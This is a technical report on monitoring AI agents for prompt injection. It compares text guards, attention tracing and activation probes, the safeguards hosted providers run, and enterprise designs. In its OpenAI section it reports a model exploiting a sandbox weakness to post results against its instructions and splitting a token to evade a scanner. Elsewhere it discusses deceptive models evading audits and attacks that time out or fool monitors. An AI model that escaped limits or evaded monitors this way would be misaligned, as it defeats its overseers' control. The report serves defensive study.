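| None | 26.2% | 0% | 50.4% |
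| DeBERTa text classifier | 9.8% | 64.9% | 27.2% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 25.8% | 72.3% |
| AgentSentry | 0.0% | 2.1% | 74.1% |

AttriGuard no longer stopped every attack. One possible reason is that He and colleagues had excluded 62 of their 944 test cases because the attack needed no tool call or the user had left the decision to outside content. MELON raised false alarms on 23 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 9 of 97 in Zhu and colleagues' own test on the same model. Zhu and colleagues argue that their nine alarms were justified because the user had told the agent to follow unverified outside instructions, such as a to-do list on a website. A company whose agents routinely do such work would probably still count them as false alarms.

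The AgentSentry results come only from its own developers. No attack succeeded in 949 attempts on each of three models, but they calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 0.39% per model.

On office tasks under attack, an undefended Qwen3-Max agent made 4.5 model calls and took 26 seconds. AttriGuard raised this to 7.9 calls and 53 seconds, and AgentSentry to 9.6 calls and 50 seconds. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry raised the number of calls from 4.5 to 8.0. MELON roughly doubles the number of calls, although its masked run can run alongside the real one. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences for their survey of prompt injection and found that none was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time, and that those acting on the agent's execution could cost up to three times as much as running without a defence.

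The table sets these methods beside the white-box monitors:

| Monitor | Extra model work | Identifies the responsible text? | Needs labelled attacks for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | One pass over each tool result by another model | Yes, if it checks each result separately | Classifiers do; a prompted model doesn't |
| AttriGuard | One rerun per tool-calling step, plus rewriting and sometimes a judge | No, it alters all outside content together | No |
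| MELON | One masked run per step | No, it merges all tool results | No |
| AgentSentry | About twice the model calls | Yes, to the passage | No |
| Attention tracing | None, but the engine must supply attention rows | Yes, to the tool description or passage | AttnLocate does; MindGuard doesn't |
| Hidden-state probe | Almost none | No | Yes |

Attackers can make a detector less effective by tuning their input against it, and most results for both text monitors and internal-signal monitors come from tests without such attacks.

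### Adding internals to a text monitor

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a formal reason to expect little from internals. A model computes its hidden state $A$ from the context $O$, so $A = f_\theta(O)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. If $Y$ is whether the agent goes on to do something unsafe, then

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

This means that, given the full context, the hidden state contains no further information about $Y$. A text monitor with unlimited capability could therefore match any probe. Real text monitors are much more limited, and a probe can use computation the agent's model has already done. The argument also assumes that the text monitor has access to the model's full context, which a provider's customer often can't see.

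Early comparisons treated probes mainly as a less compute-intensive substitute for text monitors. *Activation Monitoring* (NeurIPS workshop, 2024) reported that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers. The probes and classifiers made different errors, which suggested combining them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language models used as monitors, with a small fraction of the computation, but left open whether internal signals could reveal anything that text could not. In a preliminary test on harmful prompts, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed guard models and larger language models.

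To measure what internals add, a study has to compare a text monitor with one that reads both text and hidden states. Gao did this with thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms:

| Event to detect | Text only | Hidden states only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 37.7% caught | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Model about to refuse | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Agent about to follow planted text (AgentDojo) | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

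The gain on high-stakes requests is large partly because the text monitor used only word statistics. The refusal result is better evidence because the text monitor in that test also had forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, while the monitored model had only 3 billion parameters. Some requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that did not, adding hidden states still raised the share caught by 8.3 percentage points.

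The AgentDojo test is closest to the SSH case. After Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result with a planted instruction, the monitors had to predict whether the model would follow it. Gao ran each case ten times, and in 38 cases the agent obeyed at least once. The text monitor and the probe each caught two of these cases, and the combined monitor caught one. At a looser threshold, the text monitor and the combined monitor each caught 22, but 20% of harmless attempts set off an alarm instead of the intended 10%. The test covered one type of attack and one layer of one model, and it fell two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. The results give an operator no reason to expect a benefit from internals, though they don't rule one out.

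Probes had a clearer advantage in *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which used them to stop agent runs that were going to fail. On a shopping task with a small Qwen model, stopping early saved 41.6% with a probe and 9.9% with a monitor that used only the agent's behaviour. Adding the behavioural features to the probe did not improve it. But these features were simple and needed little compute, and a capable language model reading the transcript might have closed some of the gap. The runs also failed for ordinary reasons, without an attacker.

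*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor needs the model's original run. The monitor is a small set of extra weights that the researchers switch on after the model has answered, so it can read the stored computation without changing the answer. Its task is to detect whether a user's hint, or an instruction planted in a pull request, changed the model's decision. The researchers trained some monitors on the original computation and others on a fresh run of the same model over slightly altered input. One alteration put the same words into a single message, another added a system prompt, and another paraphrased the text.

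In the tests with hints, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original computation and 0.95 to 0.97 with the best substitute. Across both tasks, the original computation was ahead by at most 0.014. This is encouraging for a customer who can replay saved text through its own copy of an open-weight model. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text classifiers, because every substitute still used the agent's own weights. The original computation helped more when rewording the question changed what the model would have answered without the hint.

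The same study tried two simpler methods. A score based on the probabilities of the two possible answers reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, but asking the model directly whether the hint had changed its answer reached only 0.64 to 0.80. Every answer was a single token, so a tool call with a long argument could be much harder to judge.

For an enterprise that already runs its own engine, a probe is still easy to add. Gao measured the delay from copying one layer's hidden states from a 7-billion-parameter model and found no measurable delay for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight. The operator could run the probe at every step and use AttriGuard only on the steps the probe flags. If the probe flagged 10% of harmless steps and 95% of attacks, this would avoid about nine in ten reruns, but AttriGuard would never check the other 5% of attacks. The case for internal access is weaker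 for a company that would have to give up a hosted model to get it, at least if the company only wants to catch more injections. Such a company may still want attention tracing, because it can identify a source without rerunning the model.

### What happens outside the model

**Executed code.** Suppose the agent runs an installation script that copies the SSH key to another server. If the model wrote only the command that started the script and never read the script itself, its attention and hidden states contain nothing about the key. The operator needs a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, and operating system logs that show what the script did.

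An agent may save a planted instruction from a web page to a file or memory on Monday and follow it on Tuesday. As with a plan that the agent wrote itself, tracing attention then leads back to the note but not to the web page. Text-based monitors also miss some attacks of this kind. Zhang and colleagues tested 96 attacks that used delayed triggers, poisoned memory or instructions spread over several sources. Of these, 11 succeeded against AgentSentry, 32 against MELON and 71 against AttriGuard. MELON also blocked the message the user wanted to send, so the agent completed none of the tasks. If the memory store recorded the source of each entry, a monitor could treat the note as web content.

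If one model summarises a web page and another acts on the summary, a monitor on the second model can trace a tool call only to the summary. An instruction planted in the page may then look like a recommendation from the first model. To trace the call to the page, the operator has to monitor both models and pass the source of the text along with the summary, which is difficult if another company runs the first model.

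**Unlogged actions.** A general tool such as a command shell can do many things that the agent's tool log doesn't list separately. An agent can also cause harm without calling a tool, by persuading the user to do something. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 73% worked through the agent's text reply, for example by recommending an expensive purchase. A white-box monitor that runs only when the model makes a tool call would also miss these replies.

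### The honest-model assumption

Most of these monitors are based on the assumption, often implicit, that the model tries to do what the user asked and goes wrong because outside text misleads it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume that the attack comes from outside content and exclude collusion by the model's provider. They do not consider a model that pursues an unwanted goal of its own.

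The agent might open the SSH key without any planted instruction, because its training gave it a tendency to collect credentials. AttriGuard weakens the outside text and reruns the step, but the tendency remains, so the model may propose the same call and pass the test. AgentSentry finds no passage to remove. MELON raises an alarm only if the model also opens the key in the masked run, and it would then wrongly attribute the call to the outside content. A guard model would find no planted instruction in the tool results. An attention method may trace the call to the user's request or the model's own reasoning, which would look normal. A probe trained on planted text is designed to detect a different event.

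AgentSentry also relies on the agent's model to quote suspicious passages. This is reasonable if the model is just easy to mislead, but a deceptive model could leave a passage out. Using a different model for the audit would reduce this risk, although two models with similar training may share the same flaw.

Internal access could be more valuable here because a model's text may hide what it is doing. Oldfield and colleagues showed that a monitor can read information that appears nowhere in the text. They added a random vector to a model's hidden state or subtracted it, then trained a monitor to tell which they had done. They could label each example correctly because they had inserted the signal themselves. A developer training a probe for a model's own bad intentions would need reliable examples of a model acting on them, which are hard to label when the model may be hiding its reasons.

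Limits on what the agent can do apply regardless of why it acts. If the operating system denies the agent access to ~/.ssh, the agent can't read the keys there, whether the attempt originated from a web page or from the model.

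## How hosted providers run such monitors and what customers receive

Google and Anthropic use probes on hidden states to screen the traffic of their hosted models, and both have published details. The probes are designed to detect users seeking help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. The published results show what a white-box monitor costs to run at a provider's scale and how many requests it blocks. But they don't show whether these probes would catch the attack in the SSH case, where the user is honest and the hostile text comes from outside.

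### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Each probe uses the hidden states of the prompt, but not the response, from one layer in the middle of the model. Google drew on the findings for the probes it now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

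Input length was the main difficulty. The attacks in the training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens, but users can send Gemini about a million. To test longer inputs, the researchers surrounded short requests with code from GitHub repositories. The harmless prompts they built this way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A simple linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose the 20 tokens of a malicious request score 8 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is −0.9998, so the probe raises no alarm. Taking the highest score instead gives 8 and catches the request, but makes false alarms more likely.

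The design the researchers selected is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest average:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ is a weight that the probe also computes from the token's hidden state. With equal weights, ten malicious tokens in a row that each score 8 would still average 8, while one stray token at 8 among nine at −1 would average −0.1.

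The table compares several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to judge the same requests. The last column averages the results over all the test sets, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
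|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest window (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

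Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. An enterprise with a smaller model and shorter contexts may be able to afford it.

The weighted error understates the selected probe's weakness against determined attackers. The probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns and more than two fifths of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. One variant of the probe had a higher weighted error (2.50%) than Flash (2.04%) and Pro (2.21%), although they write that it outperformed all the language models. It only did better than the smallest model, Flash Lite (3.71%).

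The probe's advantage is that it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, so Google's researchers tested the two together. A very low or very high probe score is final, and the uncertain prompts in between go to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, and a combination could achieve a lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

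### Anthropic's activation-based classifiers

Anthropic started with two classifiers that read only text, one checking the user's prompt and the other checking the model's response. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations tested.

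Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid most of this overhead by reusing what the model had already computed (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the model's final layer as a detector worked better, outperforming a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

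*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that combines a probe with a text classifier. The probe reads the hidden states of every layer while the model writes, and updates a running average of its scores at each token. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the prompt and response together. The system then adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and uses the sum to decide whether to refuse.

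With a single label for each conversation, a probe can learn to suspect innocent openings, as probably happened in Kulkarni's tests. Anthropic's researchers avoid this by weighting the loss at each position by the probe's own smoothed score $\bar z_t$:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

They set $\tau$ to 1. If one position in the opening scores −3 and one in the harmful part scores 2, their weights are 0.007 and 0.993. The opening gets almost no weight, so the probe can score it as harmless without a penalty. An operator with labels for whole agent sessions could use the same method when the planted text arrives at step 30.

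The researchers compared four versions of the system. Attackers tried to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
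|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the total extra computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The gain in robustness is less certain, because attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the fourth system, and at the third system's rate they would have found one or two.

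Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05% for the final one. The paper's own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs, which didn't use a probe, refused less than the final system. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the final system ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it counts everything the system would have refused, including any real attacks.

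Adding the probe saved money, and the probe and text classifier together caught more jailbreaks than either did alone. Their errors also overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the test set, which slightly inflates the combination's result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### Safeguards in Anthropic's newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the same two-stage design for detecting cyberattacks. A probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a separate language model. The two models have the same weights, but only Fable 5 is generally available, and it has extra safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. The card discusses activations in connection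 with cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 keeps the split between a restricted public model and a less restricted one.

Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers mainly on long agent tasks. ExploitBench tests whether an agent can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench sessions, after an average of 27 turns. That may be soon enough to stop an exploit that takes hundreds of turns, but an agent can read an SSH key and send it off in two turns.

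The same card reports prompt injection results separately, with and without safeguards, but these results don't show whether the safeguards read text, activations or both. The table shows how often attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded.

| Setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards | With updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.45% | 0.41% | – |
| Computer use | 0.82% | 0.46% | – |
| Browser use | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |

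Safeguards made little difference in coding, where there were few successful attacks to prevent. They made a large difference in the browser, but how well they worked depended on the model. The deployed version let through 6.5% of attacks on Mythos 5 and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic developed the update in response to the 6.5% result, so a fresh set of attacks would be a fairer test of it. By the rule of thumb used earlier for zero events, no successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of about 2% of scenarios.

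Browser attacks also failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article describes this as a result for Anthropic's own software, and the June card also describes deploying the updated safeguards across Anthropic's products. A company that builds its own browser agent on the API may not get the same protection. There is a similar difference for ordinary harmful requests. Anthropic reported in July that its system prompt on claude.ai made Opus 5 handle them better than it did through the API without one. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which accompanied the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

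Anthropic also reads activations before it releases a model. In its own assessment of Mythos 5, the company found signs that the model represented some reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. A monitor would need this kind of evidence if the model itself were at fault. Customers receive the published conclusions but no signal from their own sessions.

### OpenAI's monitoring of whole sessions

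OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. The public project it was working on asked for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results to GitHub.

In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and put them back together while its program ran. No single step contained the whole token, so a check on individual actions could not detect it. The model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

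OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions so far. If the model appears to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out.

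These are useful case reports, but OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. The replays covered a small number of cases, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same action again. The post does not mention activations, though nobody would have needed them in at least the token case, because the model had written down what it was doing.

Anthropic found the reasoning text of Mythos 5 somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. If reasoning becomes less readable, monitors that rely on it will get worse, and activations may become more useful to the provider. Monitoring also uses hardware that could do other work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in remarks quoted on the blog thezvi that the company had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

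Customers could build part of OpenAI's monitor themselves. They have the tool calls in order, so they can check a whole session for signs that the agent is working around a restriction. But they can't read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's hosted models, and it was the raw reasoning that made the token case easy to interpret.

### From alarm to response

What a customer sees after an alarm depends on the product. Anthropic describes three arrangements for Fable 5. In its own apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead, and the user receives a notice. In the ordinary API, the request fails and the response includes a reason with a category. Developers can choose to have the older model answer instead, and the response then records the switch. In some other Anthropic products, the switch is automatic and customers can't turn it off, but the session includes an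 event for it.

The customer gets a refusal or a response from a different model, plus a category, but not a score or the passage that caused the alarm. The customer probably sees no sign of most of the probe's alarms. In the Sonnet 4.5 trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so about 99 in every 100 escalations would have ended with a normal answer.

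A provider can also intervene without telling the user. A comment in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quotes the first version of the Fable 5 card, which said the safeguard against frontier AI development would "not be visible to the user" and would limit the model's effectiveness. Two days after publication, Anthropic updated the card to describe a switch to an Opus model instead. Someone investigating an agent's strange behaviour can find a visible switch in a log, but could mistake a silent intervention for a bad answer from the model.

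Switching models can affect security even when the customer can see the switch. With safeguards on, prompt injection in coding succeeded in 0.41% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned on. An agent that falls back in the middle of a coding task may therefore become easier to hijack. In the browser, with the deployed safeguards, the ranking was reversed, so whether a switch raises or lowers the risk depends on the task. An attacker might also plant text about exploits in a web page to trigger the classifier and stop the agent's work. Customers should log which model produced each tool call and test what their agent does when a request fails halfway through a task.

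The options Anthropic documents for Fable 5 let customers choose what happens after an alarm, but not change the threshold that triggers it. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for access with fewer restrictions, for example through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Keeping the threshold out of customers' control makes sense for dangerous requests, because a customer who could raise it could also switch off the protection. It makes less sense for prompt injection, because there the monitor protects the customer, who knows best how many false alarms its staff can handle.

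A provider's average refusal rate may also be a poor guide to the rate a particular customer will see. A security company, for example, sends harmless requests that look like attacks. Google's selected probe flagged 6.7% of short requests of this kind, and Flash, used as a judge, flagged 14.1%. Anthropic wrote that it had favoured coverage over precision to launch Fable 5 sooner and would improve precision afterwards. A customer can measure the effect by sending the same few hundred harmless tasks every week and counting refusals. This shows when the provider's system has changed, but not why a particular request failed.

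Anthropic also writes in the June card that it has much less ability to monitor its model at other organisations than in-house, and that it expects those organisations to notice steps towards serious harm, partly from the model's visible reasoning. But customers of the newest Claude models receive only a summary of the reasoning or an empty field, so their main evidence is the tool calls.

### Text filters from the cloud companies

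Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell filters for prompt injection that are separate from any one model. Azure Prompt Shields, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google Model Armor examine text, so they need no access to activations, and a customer can use them to check the input of a model that runs elsewhere. They give the customer more control than the built-in safeguards do:

| | Azure Prompt Shields | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor |
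|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Attack detected or not, for the prompt and for each document | Action taken, type of filter and confidence level | Match or no match, with a confidence level |
| What the customer can adjust | Whether to block or only report, when used as a model's content filter | Filter strength; whether to block or only report | Confidence needed for a match; whether to block or only report |

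Settings and limits in these products change often, so a customer should confirm them for its own region and interface.

Prompt Shields returns a separate result for each document, so in the SSH case an alarm identifies the web page if the customer submits it as its own document. Some Bedrock interfaces require the customer to mark the text to be checked for prompt attacks, and a developer who marks only the user's message leaves the web page unchecked.

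Like guard models, all three evaluate only the text, so they may flag a README that the agent is supposed to follow. Their results are easier to audit than those of a probe inside a hosted model, which customers have no comparable way to test. The customer has the exact text it submitted and can resubmit it, perhaps with one sentence removed, to find out what caused the alarm.

### Could providers sell tracing as a service?

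Wang and colleagues propose that providers sell MindGuard's protection as an added service, which seems natural because only the provider of a hosted model can read its attention weights. The service would also help customers whose provider rejects edited conversations, because the provider could itself rerun the step without the suspect text to confirm what the attention weights suggest.

The provider would need information that only the customer has:

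| Information | Example in the SSH case | Why the provider can't work it out alone |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | This text came from a web page, this from a colleague's email | The interface marks a tool result but not the different sources inside it |
| Authority rules | A web page may supply facts but not choose a file path | The rule depends on the task and may change with each request |
| Sensitive actions | No reading in ~/.ssh without the user's request | The customer runs the tool and sets its permissions |
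| History of saved text | Monday's note in the agent's memory came from a web page | The memory may be on the customer's own servers |

Labels take the most work. One call to a mailbox tool can return 20 emails from 20 senders, and the agent's software would have to mark where each begins and ends. The labels must also be impossible to forge from inside the text, or an attacker could write an email that is labeled as coming from the user. Sending the labels separately, as positions in the text, would be safer than inserting tags.

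The provider could send the customer a short record with each tool call. For a ReadFile call, the record might show that the web page was the strongest outside influence on the file path, whether that influence was low, medium or high, and which authority rule the call broke. The customer's software would still have to refuse the call. The record would be more useful than a refusal that gives only a category, because the customer could remove the page and let the agent continue.

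Computation is a manageable obstacle. In the small Qwen2 model from the earlier example, copying out all the attention rows for a 40-token call at 100,000 tokens of context would produce about 2.7 GB of data. Summing the weights by source on the GPU would reduce that to about half a megabyte for 20 sources. MindGuard and AttnLocate also need details about individual tokens, so they would need an amount somewhere in between. A provider would still have to change its attention code across a very large number of servers, for a method whose developers tested it only on fairly small open-weight models.

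Providers would probably not show customers the exact scores. Anyone can open an account, so an attacker could submit hundreds of versions of a planted instruction and keep the one with the lowest score. In the BASIS tests, attacks optimised against the breach probe's scores evaded it more often. Reporting only a coarse level gives an attacker less information, though even a yes-or-no result helps somewhat over many attempts.

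Providers also have reason to withhold raw attention weights and hidden states, which might help a competitor copy the model. Anthropic already encrypts reasoning, partly to prevent such copying, and runs a classifier against it. A report that traced a tool call through the model's hidden reasoning and quoted the decisive sentence would also reveal part of that reasoning. The provider could instead report only the customer's own label for the source, for example that the call came from the web page by way of the reasoning.

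A customer would then be paying for a judgement that it couldn't check directly. It could plant instructions in its own trials and measure how often the service identifies the correct source. For a disputed incident, an outside auditor could examine the scores under a confidentiality agreement, but only if the provider had kept them, which a customer with a zero-retention arrangement may not want.

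As of October 2026, no major provider appears to offer such a service publicly. The documents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI describe systems that block or pause without attributing a tool call to a source. The three cloud filters check text before or after the model runs. A large customer might negotiate such a service privately, but anyone else who wants to trace a tool call through attention needs a model whose weights they can run.

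## How an enterprise runs such monitoring on an open-weight model

An enterprise that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can build the whole check itself. But as of October 2026, no enterprise appears to have published an account of using a model's internals to stop injected tool calls, so a company that wants to try has to combine research prototypes with lessons from other monitors that have run in production.

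The closest documented deployment, from 2025, is at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that look for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages to Rakuten's agents. The probes read the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that answers the user. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, the aim was to keep personal data from reaching external model providers.

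The best probe had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when the developers prompted the same Llama model to find the data. It also cost 10 to 500 times less to run than larger models that did comparably well. However, a smaller fine-tuned text classifier did at least as well on real messages. All these figures come from the vendor and its customer. The deployment shows that a company can run probes on live traffic even when privacy rules force it to train them on synthetic data. Rakuten's deployment did not test whether such probes would catch a hijacked tool call.

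### Label the context while assembling it

Monitoring starts in the software that assembles the prompt, because that software still has a record of where each piece of text came from. A monitor that runs later has to reconstruct those sources. MindGuard finds each item by matching its text, which becomes ambiguous if the same sentence appears twice. According to Gao and colleagues, AttnLocate maps sources using the markers that separate parts of the context and notes on where the text originated.

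A monitor that relies on markers in the text can be misled. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), which describes a text-based monitor for changes in an agent's behaviour, reports false alerts from automatic notices, such as reminders and tool notifications, that the agent's software treated as user input. A filter that recognises these notices by their markers and skips them cut false alerts by an estimated 80% in the developers' own sessions. Such a filter would be risky against prompt injection, because an attacker could put a forged marker in a web page to make the monitor skip it.

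The labels therefore belong in a separate table of positions. In the SSH case, it might look like this:

| Tokens | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0–899 | System prompt | The company |
| 900–2,399 | Description of ReadFile | File server, version 1.4 |
| 2,400–2,431 | Request to read /tmp/hello.txt | The user |
| 2,432–5,120 | Result of the browsing tool | An outside website |

To build the table, the software records the character positions of each piece as it joins them, tokenises the finished text once, and converts the character positions to token positions. It tokenises only once because tokenising each piece separately can produce different tokens where two pieces meet. A token that spans two sources should get the label of the less trusted one. An automatic test can turn each labelled range back into text and compare it with the original, which would catch a fault like the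 extra start marker in Attention Tracker's code.

A mailbox tool should return each email separately so that each can have its own label. Text that the agent writes is harder to label. The cautious rule is to give it the lowest authority of anything the agent has read, but this would label everything the agent writes after opening its first web page as web content. A workable compromise is to apply the rule only to saved notes and summaries for other agents, which the monitor can't trace back to the original page through attention.

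### Write down who may cause what

The company then needs a rule for each class of call. A first version could be as short as this:

| Class of call | Sources that may cause it | Response if another source does |
|---|---|---|
| Search, read public pages | Any | None |
| Read project files | The user, files the user named | Log |
| Change or delete files | The user, files the user named | Ask the user |
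| Send a message outside the company, spend money | The user | Ask the user, and refuse if there is no answer |
| Read passwords or keys | The user, by naming the file | Block |

AttnLocate's authority check can enforce such rules. The phrase "files the user named" covers the README problem, because the user's request gives the named file extra authority for that task.

Some calls need rules for individual arguments. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the amount has to come from the invoice, so a rule that only the user may influence a payment would raise an alarm every time. The recipient's account number should come from the company's own list of suppliers, since an attacker would want to change it. MindGuard and AttnLocate don't trace each argument separately, so a company would have to add per-argument tracing. For the account number, it can just compare the number with the list.

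### Hold the call until the check is finished

The check belongs in the client, between the finished call and its execution:

1. The client recognises the call and assigns it to a class.
2. Ordinary permission checks refuse anything the agent may never do, whatever the reason.
3. If the class requires it, the client asks the monitor for a score and sends the table of positions.
4. The client applies the rule and logs the result.
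5. It executes exactly the call it checked. If anyone changes an argument, the check starts again.

The company must also decide what happens if the score arrives late or not at all. The agent can read a public page without a score, but a payment should wait for one. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a page so long that the monitor runs out of time and the payment goes through.

### Choose which calls to check

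The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how many calls it checks. For example, a company's agents might make 20,000 tool calls a day, 2,000 of them risky. Its monitor might have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and each review would take ten minutes.

| Calls checked per day | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 risky calls | 0.5% | 10 | 100 minutes |
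| All 20,000 calls | 0.5% | 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 2,000 risky calls | 3.7% | 74 | 12 hours 20 minutes |

One analyst could handle the first workload alongside other duties, while the second would take more than two people full time. Even in the first case, somebody has to be available whenever the agents run, because the ten alarms will come at different times.

The 3.7% in the last row is Fomin's rate at the stricter threshold, and it might differ for tool calls. *Looking Inside*, a post by the security company Zenity Labs on what seems to be the same research, gives the same figure. Zenity Labs considers this too high for a standalone product and recommends the probe as one part of a larger system. If a second check, such as rerunning the step, dismissed nine in ten of the 74 false alarms, the analyst would have about seven left to review.

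Calls that read secrets have to count as risky. Companies often define risky calls as those that write, send or spend, but that definition would miss the SSH case, because ReadFile changes nothing and the damage happens when the key leaves the company. A general command shell also has to count as risky, unless a sandbox limits what it can reach.

A probe needs so little computation that the company can score all 20,000 calls and raise alarms only for the risky ones. The other scores can help an investigator find the step where a session started to go wrong.

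### Inspect during generation or replay afterwards

Reading the internals as the model writes requires a plugin in the production engine, while replay requires hardware for a second copy of the model. Suppose each of the 2,000 risky calls has a context of 100,000 tokens and the second copy processes 10,000 tokens a second. Each replay then takes ten seconds, and the day's replays take about five and a half hours. Replaying all 20,000 calls would take about 56 hours, so the company would need three replay copies to finish within a day.

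Replay is a sensible way to start, since a fault in the monitor can't interrupt the agents and the company can test several monitors on the same saved sessions. Replay can also be used to check a payment before it is made, where a ten-second wait may be acceptable. Monitoring during generation makes more sense once the company has settled on a method and wants to block calls that users are waiting for.

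### Run it silently first

*ToolContractGate* (2026) proposes checking tool calls against trusted, versioned contracts, and recommends two stages of testing before a system blocks anything. The company first replays recorded sessions through the system, after removing confidential details and having people check the labels. It then runs the system on live traffic without letting it act, and counts the calls the system would have blocked and the reviews it would have caused. The researchers had not yet carried out either stage.

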